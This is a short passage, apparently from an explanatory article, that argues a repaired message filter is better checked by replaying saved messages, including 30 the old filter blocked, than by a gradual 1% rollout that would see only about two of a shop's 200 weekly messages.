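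The repaired product therefore needs to pass the old tests as well as new ones based on the attack. After the 2026 incident, Anthropic said it would release risky changes gradually and watch them for longer. This works well for common problems but poorly for rare ones. If the messaging company used its repaired filter for 1% of users, the filter would check only about two of the shop's 200 weekly messages. The company would learn more by running the saved messages, including the 30 that the old filter blocked, through the repaired filter before release.
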